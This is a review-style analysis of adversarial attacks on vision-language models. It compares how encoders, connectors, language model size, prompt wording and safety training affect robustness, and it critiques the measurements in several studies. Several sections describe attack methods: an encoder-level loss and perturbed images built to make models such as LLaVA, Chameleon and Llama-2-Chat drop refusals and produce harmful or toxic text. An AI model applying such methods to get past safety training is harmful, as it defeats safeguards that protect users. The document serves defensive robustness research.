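Fog and low contrast can degrade captions much more with robust encoders than with CLIP, a weakness that tests on clean images miss. Malik and colleagues degraded COCO photographs at five levels of severity and measured how much the caption score fell from the mildest level to the worst. In fog, it fell by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE⁴ and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. With reduced contrast, it fell by 31% with CLIP and by about 94% with both robust encoders. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, so an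 encoder that has learned to ignore small differences may miss the content of the picture as well as the perturbation. JPEG compression, which mostly alters fine detail, lowered the score by 11% with CLIP but by only 3% with AdvXLCLIP-L.

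## The connector: projection, query transformer and cross-attention

Robust encoders protect both LLaVA, which puts the image vectors into the prompt, and OpenFlamingo, which reads them through cross-attention, so the encoder matters with either connector. One connector could still be safer than the other.

A connector might remove part of the damage before the language model receives the image vectors, or it might limit how much damaged vectors disturb the text. LLaVA's projection is unlikely to do either, since it passes on one vector per patch and puts them all in the same sequence as the question. A Q-Former might remove some of the damage because it passes on far fewer numbers. Cross-attention might limit the disturbance because it keeps the image out of the text sequence, so every word starts with its own undamaged vector and the image only adds to it.

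The term "cross-attention" refers to two different designs. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) classifies the Q-Former as a cross-attention-based projector because its queries use cross-attention to read the encoder's output. The Q-Former's output vectors then go into the prompt, as LLaVA's do, whereas in a cross-attention model such as OpenFlamingo or Llama 3.2 Vision, the cross-attention layers are inside the language model.

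### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision under the same attack

Fox and colleagues (*IEEE Access*) made the most direct comparison of a projection model with Llama 3.2 Vision. They took 500 random questions from the VQAv2 validation set and attacked each model end to end with untargeted PGD at six perturbation budgets. The number of steps rose from 5 at 2/255 to 30 at 255/255.

The table gives their accuracies in per cent and the drops in percentage points, with relative drops calculated from these figures.

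| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Drop | Relative drop | Llama 3.2 Vision | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 87.4 | | | 42.8 | | |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 8.0% | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15.4% |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 6.8 | 7.8% | 32.4 | 10.4 | 24.3% |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 9.6% | 33.0 | 9.8 | 22.9% |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 12.1% | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15.4% |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 22.9% | 37.4 | 5.4 | 12.6% |
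| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 41.2% | 31.4 | 10.2 | 24.5% |

Llama's last drop is measured from a clean score of 41.6 because Fox and colleagues had to restart that run with newly drawn questions.

They conclude that Llama could be considered the more robust model in this setup, "based on the relative decrease in performance". But they compare absolute losses, which reach a maximum of 36.0 points for LLaVA and 10.4 for Llama. Llama loses a larger share of its accuracy than LLaVA at all four budgets up to 16/255, and three times as large a share at 4/255. It also loses more points at 4/255 and 8/255.

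Llama does better on both measures only at budgets of 128/255 and 255/255. Results at these budgets are weak evidence about hidden tampering, because a change of 128 levels can turn a black pixel mid-grey.

### Llama's low score on clean images

Llama's clean score of 42.8 is far below the 75.2 that Fox and colleagues quote as Meta's own result. They suspect that their prompt format, image preprocessing or generation settings didn't suit the model. The choice of model version could also explain the gap. The label "8B-2" presumably refers to the 11-billion-parameter model, which Meta released in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and it's unclear from the label which one they tested.

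Fox and colleagues argue that the low score matters less because they measure the change from each model's own baseline. But a faulty setup can also shrink that change. If the wrong prompt format spoils a fixed share of Llama's answers whatever the image shows, the attack has fewer correct answers left to spoil. If this reduced a true accuracy of 75.2% to 42.8%, the loss of 9.8 points at 8/255 would correspond to about 17 points with a correct setup, twice LLaVA's loss.

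The setup may instead have kept Llama from making much use of the image. Its accuracy of 42.8% is slightly below the question-only model's 44.26%. If Llama was mostly guessing from the text, larger perturbations would have had little further effect, and its accuracy would level off as the table shows. Running the same setup without images would have tested this.

Llama's results are also noisy. Its attacked scores span six points, from 31.4 to 37.4, and six separate samples of 500 questions would typically span about five even if the model's true accuracy never changed. The first five runs probably shared their questions, because all of them gave a clean score of exactly 42.8. If so, sampling explains less of the variation, and the variation suggests that the attack was weak, since Llama scored five points higher at 128/255 than at 4/255.

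### How weak the attack was

At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, such as an empty field for a question about sheep. LLaVA still scored 51.4%, not far above the question-only model, so the attack had about the same effect as removing the picture.

Other attacks on LLaVA did much more damage than Fox and colleagues' attack, with far smaller changes to the image. At 8/255, Fox and colleagues left the 13-billion-parameter model with a score of 79.0%, more than twice what a LLaVA of that size scored when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it with APGD. Malik and colleagues' ensemble attack reduced the 7-billion-parameter version's score to zero.

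The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes white-box attacks as a common way to establish the upper bound of a model's vulnerability. An attack can do this only if it comes close to finding the worst image within the perturbation budget. Several details of the attack by Fox and colleagues probably kept it from doing so.

One is the small number of steps. At 2/255, the attack took five steps of half a level each, or 2.5 levels in total. That is just enough to reach the limit of 2, so a pixel value that moves in the wrong direction once falls short.

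The paper also leaves its loss unclear. Its explanation of PGD includes the true answer in the loss, but its formula for the actual experiment contains only the weights, the image and the question. A language model's loss is always computed on some text, and an attack that lowers the probability of an answer needs that text to be the answer. If the experiment used the answer the model gave on the clean image, the attack makes sense. If it used the question, the attack made the question's words harder to predict, and any effect on the answer was a by-product.

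Fox and colleagues also ran both models in half precision, which can mask gradients. This may have affected Llama more than LLaVA, since Meta's engineers had numerical trouble with Llama's cross-attention layers, but Fox and colleagues didn't test this.

Finally, the scoring understates the damage. The paper names standard VQA accuracy as its measure but describes a more generous rule. An answer counts as correct if it matches any one of the human answers, or if either text contains the other, so "no" matches "snow" and "12 sheep" matches "2". This probably explains why LLaVA's clean score is nine points higher than in the tests by Cui and colleagues. It also makes Llama's low score more puzzling. Wordiness alone can't explain that score, because a long reply that contains the right answer still counts, but replies cut off too early could.

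When two models are compared, a weak attack may find most of the damaging images for one and few for the other, so a stronger attack could change their ranking at any budget.

Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a content filter it built from Llama 3.2 Vision to flag harmful images and conversations, give some evidence of what a better attack can do to this architecture. In those tests, which Fox and colleagues summarise, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%. The filter is easier to attack than a model that gives open answers, because its output is only safe or unsafe, but enough of the perturbation's effect still passed through its cross-attention layers to defeat it. No published white-box test of Llama 3.2 Vision itself seems to start from a clean VQAv2 score near 75.

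### Other differences between the two models

Even with a strong attack and a working prompt, comparing these two models couldn't isolate the effect of cross-attention, because they also differ in their encoders, in which parts the developers trained, and in the size of their language models (13 billion parameters in LLaVA and 8 billion in Llama).

The amount of training data differs even more. Meta trained Llama on about 6 billion image-text pairs and then on 500 million of higher quality, while LLaVA-1.5's connector was trained on 558,000. (The figures Fox and colleagues give for LLaVA, 595,000 pairs and 158,000 instruction examples, are for the original model of April 2023.) Meta then trained Llama further on preferred answers in several rounds.

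Any of these could affect robustness, and the encoder certainly can. Fox and colleagues suggest that the cross-attention adapter and the larger training set both likely contributed to Llama's smaller losses at high budgets. They treat this explanation as tentative and call for more work on individual components. Given the problems with the measurements, Llama's apparent advantage may not be real.

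LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are a better pair to compare, because both use a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. The ensemble attack by Schlarmann and colleagues reduced both models' accuracy on VQAv2 to about zero. With the same robust encoder in each, OpenFlamingo kept less accuracy than LLaVA, although it is also weaker on clean images. These results give no evidence that cross-attention protects a model.

### The same damaged features through different connectors

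Attacking only the encoder allows a cleaner comparison. If several models share an encoder, the attacker can compute one perturbed image and give it to all of them. Each connector then receives the same damaged features, so any difference in the answers must arise after the encoder.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, did this with an attack they call VT-Attack. It maximises three terms together:

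$$\sum_i D\left(E(x+\delta)_i,\, E(x)_i\right) + \sum_i D\left(E(x+\delta)_i,\, C_{(i)}\right) + \frac{1}{1+\cos\left(E_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta),\, T(t)\right)}.$$

Here $D$ measures difference. The first term pushes each patch vector away from its original value. The second term relies on a clustering algorithm that groups the clean image's patch vectors, which tends to put patches of the same object together. It pushes each vector away from the centre $C_{(i)}$ of its original group, so patches of a sheep no longer resemble the rest of the sheep. The last term pushes the class token away from the vector $T(t)$ of the image's caption.

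Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255 on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and asked the models for one-sentence descriptions. They scored each description by how well CLIP matched it to the clean photograph. They also ran an end-to-end attack, computed separately through each whole model, and used random noise as a control.

| Model | Encoder | Connector | Clean | Noise | End-to-end | VT-Attack |
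|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | linear projection | 31.94 | 31.65 | 24.87 | 20.33 |
| Otter | CLIP | resampler and cross-attention | 30.87 | 30.84 | 26.52 | 16.76 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP | resampler and cross-attention | 31.95 | 31.83 | 24.38 | 17.48 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | CLIP | features fed into early layers | 31.49 | 31.33 | 22.14 | 18.18 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | Q-Former | 30.44 | 30.29 | 24.33 | 20.32 |
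| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | Q-Former | 32.45 | 32.26 | 26.53 | 20.64 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | Q-Former | 31.07 | 31.13 | 24.61 | 20.47 |

None of the tested connectors repaired the features that VT-Attack had damaged. LLaVA described a dog lying on the ground as "a person holding a cellphone". The three models with a Q-Former lost between 10 and 12 points, about as much as LLaVA, so its bottleneck didn't filter out the damage either. Wang and colleagues also tested Honeybee, whose projector was designed to preserve local detail, and its score fell from 32.57 to 19.94.

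The differences among the four CLIP models are harder to interpret because their order depends on the attack. Under VT-Attack, the two cross-attention models lost the most and LLaVA lost the least. But under the end-to-end attack, Otter lost the least, at 4.4 points.

The scores are also hard to interpret because CLIP gives some similarity to any photograph paired with any sentence, and Wang and colleagues don't report what an unrelated description would score. If that value is around 20, all seven models failed completely, and the remaining gaps reflect how each model phrases a wrong description. The language models also differ, since LLaVA uses a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 here, while Otter and OpenFlamingo use MPT-7B.

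Different models gave unrelated wrong descriptions of the same perturbed image. Wang and colleagues infer that the damaged vectors passed to the connector carry no strong meaning of their own, because otherwise the descriptions should agree. A targeted attack, which gives the features a specific false meaning, might work better through some connectors than others.

Wang and colleagues also checked by hand whether the damage to Otter's answers extended to other questions. They used ten prompts each for captions, general questions and detailed descriptions, and counted an answer as a failure if it didn't match the facts.

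| Images given to Otter | Captions | General questions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| End-to-end attack | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

Outside captioning, images from the end-to-end attack hardly did better than noise, while the encoder attack worked on all three tasks. Mei and colleagues found a similar but less extreme contrast in LLaVA. Cross-attention doesn't confine the damage to the task the attacker targeted.

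### Damaged image vectors and questions that need no image

LLaVA can also lose the ability to answer questions unrelated to the picture. Wang and colleagues gave it one VT-Attack image with four such questions. Asked for the capital of France, LLaVA replied that a person is holding a red glass ball. Asked what artificial intelligence is, it repeated "in the a". Its answers about baking a cake and autumn leaves were equally meaningless.

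Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA is more sensitive than other models because its connector is only a linear layer with few parameters. They don't show the same test on other models, and one image with four questions is too little to establish how often it happens.

Perplexity measurements from the same study give the idea some support. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about its own text as the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. VT-Attack raised it from 1.7 to 4.5 for LLaVA, but only from 2.4 to 3.0 for BLIP-2 and from 2.0 to 2.5 for mPLUG-Owl2. All three models gave wrong descriptions, but LLaVA's text also became incoherent.

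The reason may be rescaling rather than the number of parameters. A Q-Former rescales its vectors in its final step, so they have a fairly normal size even when the input features are damaged. A linear layer has no such step and can pass on vectors unlike any in the language model's training. LLaVA then puts hundreds of these vectors in front of a question of perhaps ten tokens. If this is the explanation, rescaling LLaVA's image vectors should restore its answers about France but not its ability to interpret the photograph, and a larger linear connector should not help.

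A breakdown of this kind can also lower accuracy below the no-image baseline, because a model that produces gibberish gets even guessable questions wrong. The attacker doesn't need to aim for a particular wrong answer. Fluent, on-topic wrong answers would suggest a different cause, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Cross-attention might prevent this failure, because the text sequence contains no image vectors that could crowd out the question. But the cross-attention layers add image information to every text token, and a large enough addition could overwhelm the token's own content. Repeating the four questions with the same image on OpenFlamingo would be an easy first test, since OpenFlamingo has the same CLIP encoder.

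### Models trained on images and text together

The connector in all these models joins two networks that were trained separately. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question whether models trained jointly on images and text from the start have a different level of robustness. According to the paper, there is no clear reason to expect a difference, since years of research haven't made ordinary image classifiers robust either. Fox and colleagues propose Llama 4, which uses early fusion, as a next model to test.

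Joint training might affect robustness because it can adjust every part of the model to the same task, whereas a frozen CLIP encoder is not updated using the language model's errors. But joint training still uses ordinary images, so it does not penalise features that change sharply under a perturbation unless the developers add attacked images to the training data.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) described Chameleon, available with 7 and 30 billion parameters, as the only open family of early-fusion models at the time. The paper used gradients to find images that make Chameleon break its safety rules. Chameleon represents an image as a list of codes from a fixed vocabulary, much as it represents text. Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so an attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation. Without this approximation,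 a standard PGD attack could make Chameleon look robust when its gradient is only masked.

These attacks also aim to make a model break its rules rather than answer a visual question incorrectly, so their success rates don't belong in a comparison of VQA accuracy. But they show that an image attack can work without a connector. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) used PGD images to make LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter produce toxic text, so none of those models' connectors prevented the attack.

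Tests on older, much smaller models suggest that the stage at which a model combines image and text could matter when an attacker changes both. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) compared MMBT, which combines image features and text early, with designs that combine them later. Neither MMBT nor ConcatBERT, which combines them midway, was unusually vulnerable when only the image or only the text changed, but these two were the most vulnerable when both changed. An attacker who knew only the dataset fooled ConcatBERT on 73% of the inputs it had previously got right, and MMBT on 67%. Nearly all tests on LLaVA leave the question unchanged, so they would miss an effect like this.

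### An experiment that would isolate the connector

Bhagwatkar and colleagues varied the encoder, the resolution, the size of the language model and the combination of encoders, but not the connector. Their method of changing one part at a time would work for the connector too. A researcher could train three models on the same data, using a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and Vicuna-7B in each: one with LLaVA's two-layer projection, one with a Q-Former and one with cross-attention after every fourth layer.

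The comparison would also need to control for language-model training and the number of image vectors. LLaVA's recipe trains the language model, while cross-attention models usually freeze it, so each of the three connectors should be tested with both a frozen and a trained Vicuna, making six models. The projection produces 576 image vectors and a standard Q-Former produces 32. Adding a Q-Former with 576 queries would show whether a change in robustness comes from the query mechanism or just from having fewer vectors.

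The models' clean scores would have to be reasonably close, or the comparison would have the same problem as Llama's 42.8. Q-Formers normally have their own training stage on image-text pairs, so an equal number of training steps might leave that model undertrained. Training every model until its clean accuracy levels off would be fairer than stopping them all after the same number of steps. Malik and colleagues trained a separate LLaVA for each of several encoders, so training six models should be feasible.

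Each model should then be tested with two kinds of attack on the same questions. The first would use images computed on CLIP alone, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, so that every connector receives the same damaged features. The second would be an ensemble attack computed through each whole model, which would adapt to the connector. If cross-attention resisted the first attack but not the second, an attacker would only need a different perturbation, so only resistance to both would be evidence of protection.

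At 8/255, the ensemble would probably reduce all six models' scores to zero, leaving nothing to compare. A better measure would be the smallest budget at which a model gets each question wrong, found by repeating the attack at budgets between, say, 0.25/255 and 8/255. A connector that improves robustness would raise this threshold. The no-image score, random noise of the same size and a few questions unrelated to the picture would show whether a model had lost the information in the image, answered without using it or stopped producing sensible text.

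Sampling error would be manageable. If two models disagree on 10% of the questions, 2,000 shared questions give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points for the difference between them. Training also adds randomness that more questions can't reduce, so at least the projection and cross-attention models would need several training runs each. Otherwise a three-point gap might come from the order of one model's training data.

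## The language model: size, prompt wording and refusals

The connector passes its vectors to the language model, which writes the answer and could in principle make up for some of the damage. A larger model might be less affected by distorted image vectors, and a differently worded prompt might weaken their effect. Safety training might keep a model from giving harmful answers when someone has tampered with the image.

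Most of the evidence on size and prompts comes from LLaVA with Vicuna, a language model from 2023. Tests of refusals also cover Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL 2.5.

### Two sizes of Vicuna behind the same encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked two LLaVA models that use the same CLIP encoder at 336 × 336 pixels but different sizes of Vicuna. They attacked each model end to end, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, on 1,000 examples per task.

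| Task | 7B clean | 7B FGSM | 7B APGD | 13B clean | 13B FGSM | 13B APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 119.02 | 95.55 | 12.54 | 123.71 | 106.40 | 6.98 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.21 | 63.10 | 7.15 | 77.63 | 64.93 | 4.35 |
| VQAv2 | 70.00 | 57.19 | 26.73 | 75.39 | 62.49 | 33.56 |
| OKVQA | 59.18 | 48.20 | 15.68 | 62.86 | 50.90 | 23.13 |
| TextVQA | 36.73 | 24.03 | 8.08 | 40.04 | 26.28 | 10.45 |
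| VizWiz | 39.94 | 35.24 | 9.31 | 41.19 | 36.48 | 7.47 |

On clean images and under the single-step attack, the larger model scores higher on every task. Under APGD, it scores higher on three tasks and lower on the other three, including both captioning tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that a larger language model doesn't seem to make LLaVA more robust. They suggest that the attack ruins the encoder's output, so that even the 13-billion-parameter model can't use it.

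The larger model's leads under APGD are weak evidence that size helps. Its lead on OKVQA disappears when it is attacked with ordinary PGD instead, which reduced its score to 15.65, almost the same as the smaller model's score under APGD. Its seven-point lead on VQAv2 is larger than the sampling error, but both models score well below the question-only model. A larger language model may simply be better at guessing answers from the question, as models apparently do on ScienceQA. Captions are harder to guess, and the larger model has no advantage on captioning under APGD.

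Attacks on the encoder alone give a similar result. When Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP's patch vectors, the two sizes of LLaVA scored within a point of each other on VQAv2.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also list results at 4/255 and 16/255, but nearly all the larger model's PGD and APGD scores at those budgets are identical to the smaller model's, apparently by mistake. The usable comparison therefore covers one budget, one model family and a size difference of less than a factor of two, which is little evidence about models such as the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect size alone to protect a model from a white-box attack, because the attacker computes gradients through the larger model too.

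### Warnings and random text in the prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt helps LLaVA describe attacked images. The original prompt asked for a short caption. One version added that the image "could be adversarially perturbed", and another stated that it was. As controls, they put a random string of characters or an unrelated sentence about clouds before the request. The table gives COCO scores on clean images and under APGD at 8/255.

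| Prompt | 7B clean | 7B APGD | 13B clean | 13B APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 119.02 | 12.54 | 123.71 | 6.98 |
| Image could be perturbed | 112.78 | 91.46 | 125.28 | 113.54 |
| Image is perturbed | 64.11 | 54.05 | 122.10 | 114.65 |
| Random string | 120.90 | 94.61 | 120.49 | 111.69 |
| Random sentence | 108.00 | 88.45 | 120.72 | 111.13 |

Taken at face value, these results are better than any robust encoder has achieved, and they require only a change to the prompt. But a meaningless string works as well as a warning, so the warning's meaning can't explain the improvement. Telling the smaller model that the image is perturbed also nearly halves its score on clean images.

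The gains on VQAv2 were smaller. A version of the language model Mistral 7B rewrote each question, and simple rephrasing raised accuracy under APGD from 26.73% to 48.84% for the smaller LLaVA and from 33.56% to 54.77% for the larger one. Two other types of rewrite, meant as warnings, raised the smaller model's accuracy to 49.95% and 50.68%. For these, the researchers mentioned the perturbation in their instructions to Mistral and asked for a longer question with the same meaning. LLaVA itself may never have received a warning, so these rewrites may differ little from ordinary rephrasing.

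Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to their inputs when they struggle to relate them to each other. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations were fitted to the original prompt. A whole-model attack computes its gradients with a particular text in place. Write $\delta^*(p)$ for the perturbation that it finds with prompt $p$. Reusing that image with a new prompt $p'$ gives the loss

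$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x + \delta^*(p), p', y),$$

whereas an attacker who knew the new prompt would compute $\delta^*(p')$ and use that instead. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the attack for each prompt. The scores suggest that they didn't, because a fresh attack should work about as well with a random string in the prompt as without one.

The larger model's results also fit this explanation. With the four altered prompts, its caption scores were 111 to 115 on APGD images and 105 to 109 on PGD images. APGD was the stronger attack under the original prompt, but it did less damage than PGD once the prompt changed, as one would expect if its perturbations were fitted more closely to the original wording. The smaller model doesn't show this reversal.

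### The same prompts under a stronger attack

Malik and colleagues repeated the captioning test with nearly the same prompts, but used APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. They found only marginal gains for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and the starting point was also much lower.

| | Bhagwatkar and colleagues, LLaVA 7B | Malik and colleagues, LLaVA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | single APGD | APGD-Ensemble |
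| COCO, original prompt | 12.54 | 1.63 |
| COCO, altered prompts | 54.05 to 94.61 | marginal gains |

Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the attack. Single APGD can stop at a perturbation that barely prevents the one caption it targets, and a small change elsewhere in the input may bring a good caption back. The ensemble's perturbations probably distort the image features more thoroughly, so the damage persists when the prompt changes. Neither paper tests this directly, for example by measuring how far each attack moves the encoder's features.

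Malik and colleagues seem unlikely to have computed the attack with the altered prompts already in place, which would be another possible explanation. They warn that an attacker who knew those prompts could create more effective images, which implies that their own attacker didn't know them.

Even without the ensemble, a whole-model attack can work on reworded prompts if it runs long enough. In *Break the Visual Perception*, images from such an attack spoiled most of Otter's captions across ten caption prompts. Rewording should be even less effective against an encoder attack, which uses no prompt.

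Malik and colleagues found that the altered prompts gave useful additional gains with robust encoders, so they recommend changing the prompt only as an addition to a robust encoder. A defender could also draw a new random string for every request, but an attacker could average the loss over many strings, as adaptive attacks do with random noise.

### Why refusals learned from text may not cover images

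Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning them on examples of such requests paired with suitable refusals. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people rated highly. After this training, the model is very likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with the opening words of a refusal. An image attack on refusals tries to make those words less likely.

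If all the refusal training examples were text, the model learned to refuse only in response to word vectors. In LLaVA, 576 image vectors come before the request, and they can take values that no word has. Text-only training does not ensure that the model still refuses when these vectors are present. An attacker can also adjust pixels gradually to find image vectors that make a refusal less likely.

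Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) give another reason in *Seeing the Threat*. Later training can weaken what a model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. LLaVA-1.5 relies mainly on its language model's safety training, but its second training stage changes that language model using examples of questions and helpful answers. The model may therefore become less likely to refuse, even if nobody tampers with an image.

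Ren and colleagues also examined what the language model receives from a picture. For each patch $i$ of an image $x$, they took the translated vector and looked for the word $w$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ whose own vector $E_w$ points most nearly in the same direction:

$$w_i = \arg\max_{w \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\left(W g(x)_i,\, E_w\right).$$

They applied this to a picture containing a harmful request as readable text. LLaVA couldn't transcribe the text correctly, but the words nearest to the picture's vectors included "illegal" and "organ", both relevant to the request. Part of the picture's meaning had reached the language model without any of the word vectors that text-only safety training covers. This is one example, and a nearest word is only a rough guide to how the model uses a vector.

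The refusal rates also suggest that the models recognise harmful requests better in text than in pictures. When the harmful request was in the text and came with a perturbed image, LLaVA firmly refused 58% of the time. On FigStep, a collection of pictures that contain the request as text, it did so 8% of the time. The rates were 91% and 18% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 97% and 50% for InternVL 2.5. Part of the gap arises because the two collections contain different requests, and FigStep includes some for medical, legal or financial advice that a model could reasonably answer.

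### Baselines for a refusal test

A harmful-answer rate under attack means little without the rates for the same requests with no image and with a clean image. In an invented example, a model answers 10% of a set of harmful requests as text alone, 25% with an ordinary photograph and 40% with a perturbed one. The perturbation accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points, the presence of a photograph for another 15, and the weakness of the language model's own safety training for the remaining 10.

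If $h_c$ is the harmful-answer rate with the clean image and $h_p$ the rate with the perturbed one, the attack breaks at least

$$\frac{h_p - h_c}{1 - h_c}$$

of the refusals that the model gives with a clean image. In the example that is 15/75, or 20%. Random noise of the same size is a useful control here too.

Malik and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Hossain and Imteaj (2024, *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*) report the results of their refusal tests only for attacked images. They give no rates for clean images or for prompts without an image, which limits what their results can establish about the attack.

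The result also depends on who or what judges the answers. Ren and colleagues point out that some studies count every reply without a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is irrelevant. Toxicity classifiers detect offensive language, so they can miss a politely worded answer that gives dangerous help and can flag an insult that contains no such help.

### Safety training after the parts are joined

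According to Ren and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL have begun to safety-train their models after joining the vision and language parts. The model can then learn to refuse when image vectors are present, and to consider the image when judging whether a request is harmful. But unless the training includes attacked images, it doesn't penalise a model that stops refusing when an image is slightly perturbed.

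Ren and colleagues tested these models and LLaVA-1.5 on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, together with perturbed images. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into groups by majority vote over three runs, and people checked unclear cases. The table gives the share of replies in each group.

| Model | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Did not address the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
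| LLaVA-1.5 | 19% | 15% | 60% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 9% | 16% | 42% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2% | 7% | 91% | 0% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0% |

Llama's ranking depends on what counts as a successful attack. If every reply without a refusal counted, Llama would have the highest success rate of the four models, at 42% compared with 25% for LLaVA. Yet it gave fewer than half as many full answers as LLaVA. Many of its other replies were irrelevant, often because it treated a request as a question about someone's identity. Across all four collections in the study, 76% of Llama's replies failed to address the request. Its low rate of harmful answers may therefore reflect a general failure to respond usefully as well as safety training.

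Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL refused far more often than LLaVA, which is consistent with a benefit from later safety training. But the paper doesn't say which model the researchers used to compute the perturbed images. If they used LLaVA or a similar model, the attack was direct for LLaVA but only transferred to the others. The newer models also use different language models, and the requests are openly harmful, so Qwen and InternVL might refuse most of them even without an image. The table therefore doesn't show whether the higher refusal rates come from safety training with images or from better safety training on text.

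### Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat under the same attacks

Hossain and Imteaj compared two LLaVA models that both use ordinary CLIP as the image encoder. The language model is Vicuna-7B in one and Llama-2-13B-Chat in the other. Meta trained Llama-2-13B-Chat extensively to refuse harmful requests, including with several rounds of RLHF. The two attacks in the table, ImgJP and VisualAdv, each produce a single image meant to work with many different requests.

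| Attack | Harmful or toxic answers, Vicuna-7B | Harmful or toxic answers, Llama-2-13B-Chat | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 34% | 28% | MiniGPT-4 |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 52% | 43% | Perspective API |
| VisualAdv, 128/255 | 65% | 62% | Perspective API |

The model with stronger safety training does better in every row, but the margins are small. The ImgJP test used only 25 requests, so the six-point gap amounts to one or two answers. The VisualAdv test used 100 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about five points.

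The VisualAdv figures at 16/255 are also inconsistent with the paper's rates for general toxicity, so at least one of the two columns must be wrong. The figures are supposed to give the share of outputs with at least one of several toxic attributes, including general toxicity, but the rates for general toxicity alone are higher, at 60% for Vicuna and 48% for Llama 2.

Hossain and Imteaj computed the VisualAdv images on Llama 2 and the ImgJP image on MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna, so only the VisualAdv test on Llama 2 was a white-box attack. Vicuna produced more toxic text in the VisualAdv test, even though it had the advantage of facing an image computed on another model. Its refusals may be easier to break, but it is equally possible that Vicuna writes more toxic text in response to these prompts whatever the image. A clean-image baseline would have shown whether it does.

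The difference in size makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Hossain and Imteaj attribute Llama 2's better results to its safety training, which is plausible, but the model also has nearly twice as many parameters as Vicuna-7B. A better comparison would have used Vicuna-13B and computed an attack separately on each model.

At most, the results suggest that strong safety training on text gives some protection when an attacker adds an image. The protection isn't complete, since Llama-2-Chat produced toxic text for 62 of 100 prompts with a white-box image at 128/255, although a perturbation that large is easy to see.

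### How robust encoders affect harmful output

Malik and colleagues ran VisualAdv as a white-box attack on LLaVA models with different encoders. They combined the attacked images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection meant to elicit toxic text. The classifier Detoxify scored each output from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the number of toxic outputs.

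| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, the share of toxic outputs falls from about 48% with CLIP to 18% with AdvXLCLIP-L. The encoder was trained only to keep its features stable, and this prevented many toxic outputs. Malik and colleagues didn't train any of these models to refuse more often. Adversarial instruction tuning adds only a little protection, as it did for captions.

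The rates with AdvXLCLIP-L hardly depend on the budget. Raising it eightfold, from 16/255 to 128/255, adds only 54 toxic outputs. Perhaps the prompts themselves cause much of the remaining toxicity, and it would occur with a clean image too. If so, the encoder blocks more of the attack's effect than one would infer from the raw counts.

Some of the variation between budgets probably comes from the attack. With CLIP, toxic outputs fall from 573 to 503 when the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255, which wouldn't happen with a perfect attack. VisualAdv uses one image for many prompts, so one poor optimisation affects the whole count. Repeating the attack from several starting images would reduce this error, but testing on more prompts would not.

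FARE⁴ helps at the two smaller budgets but does worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255, which is 32 times the largest perturbation in its training.

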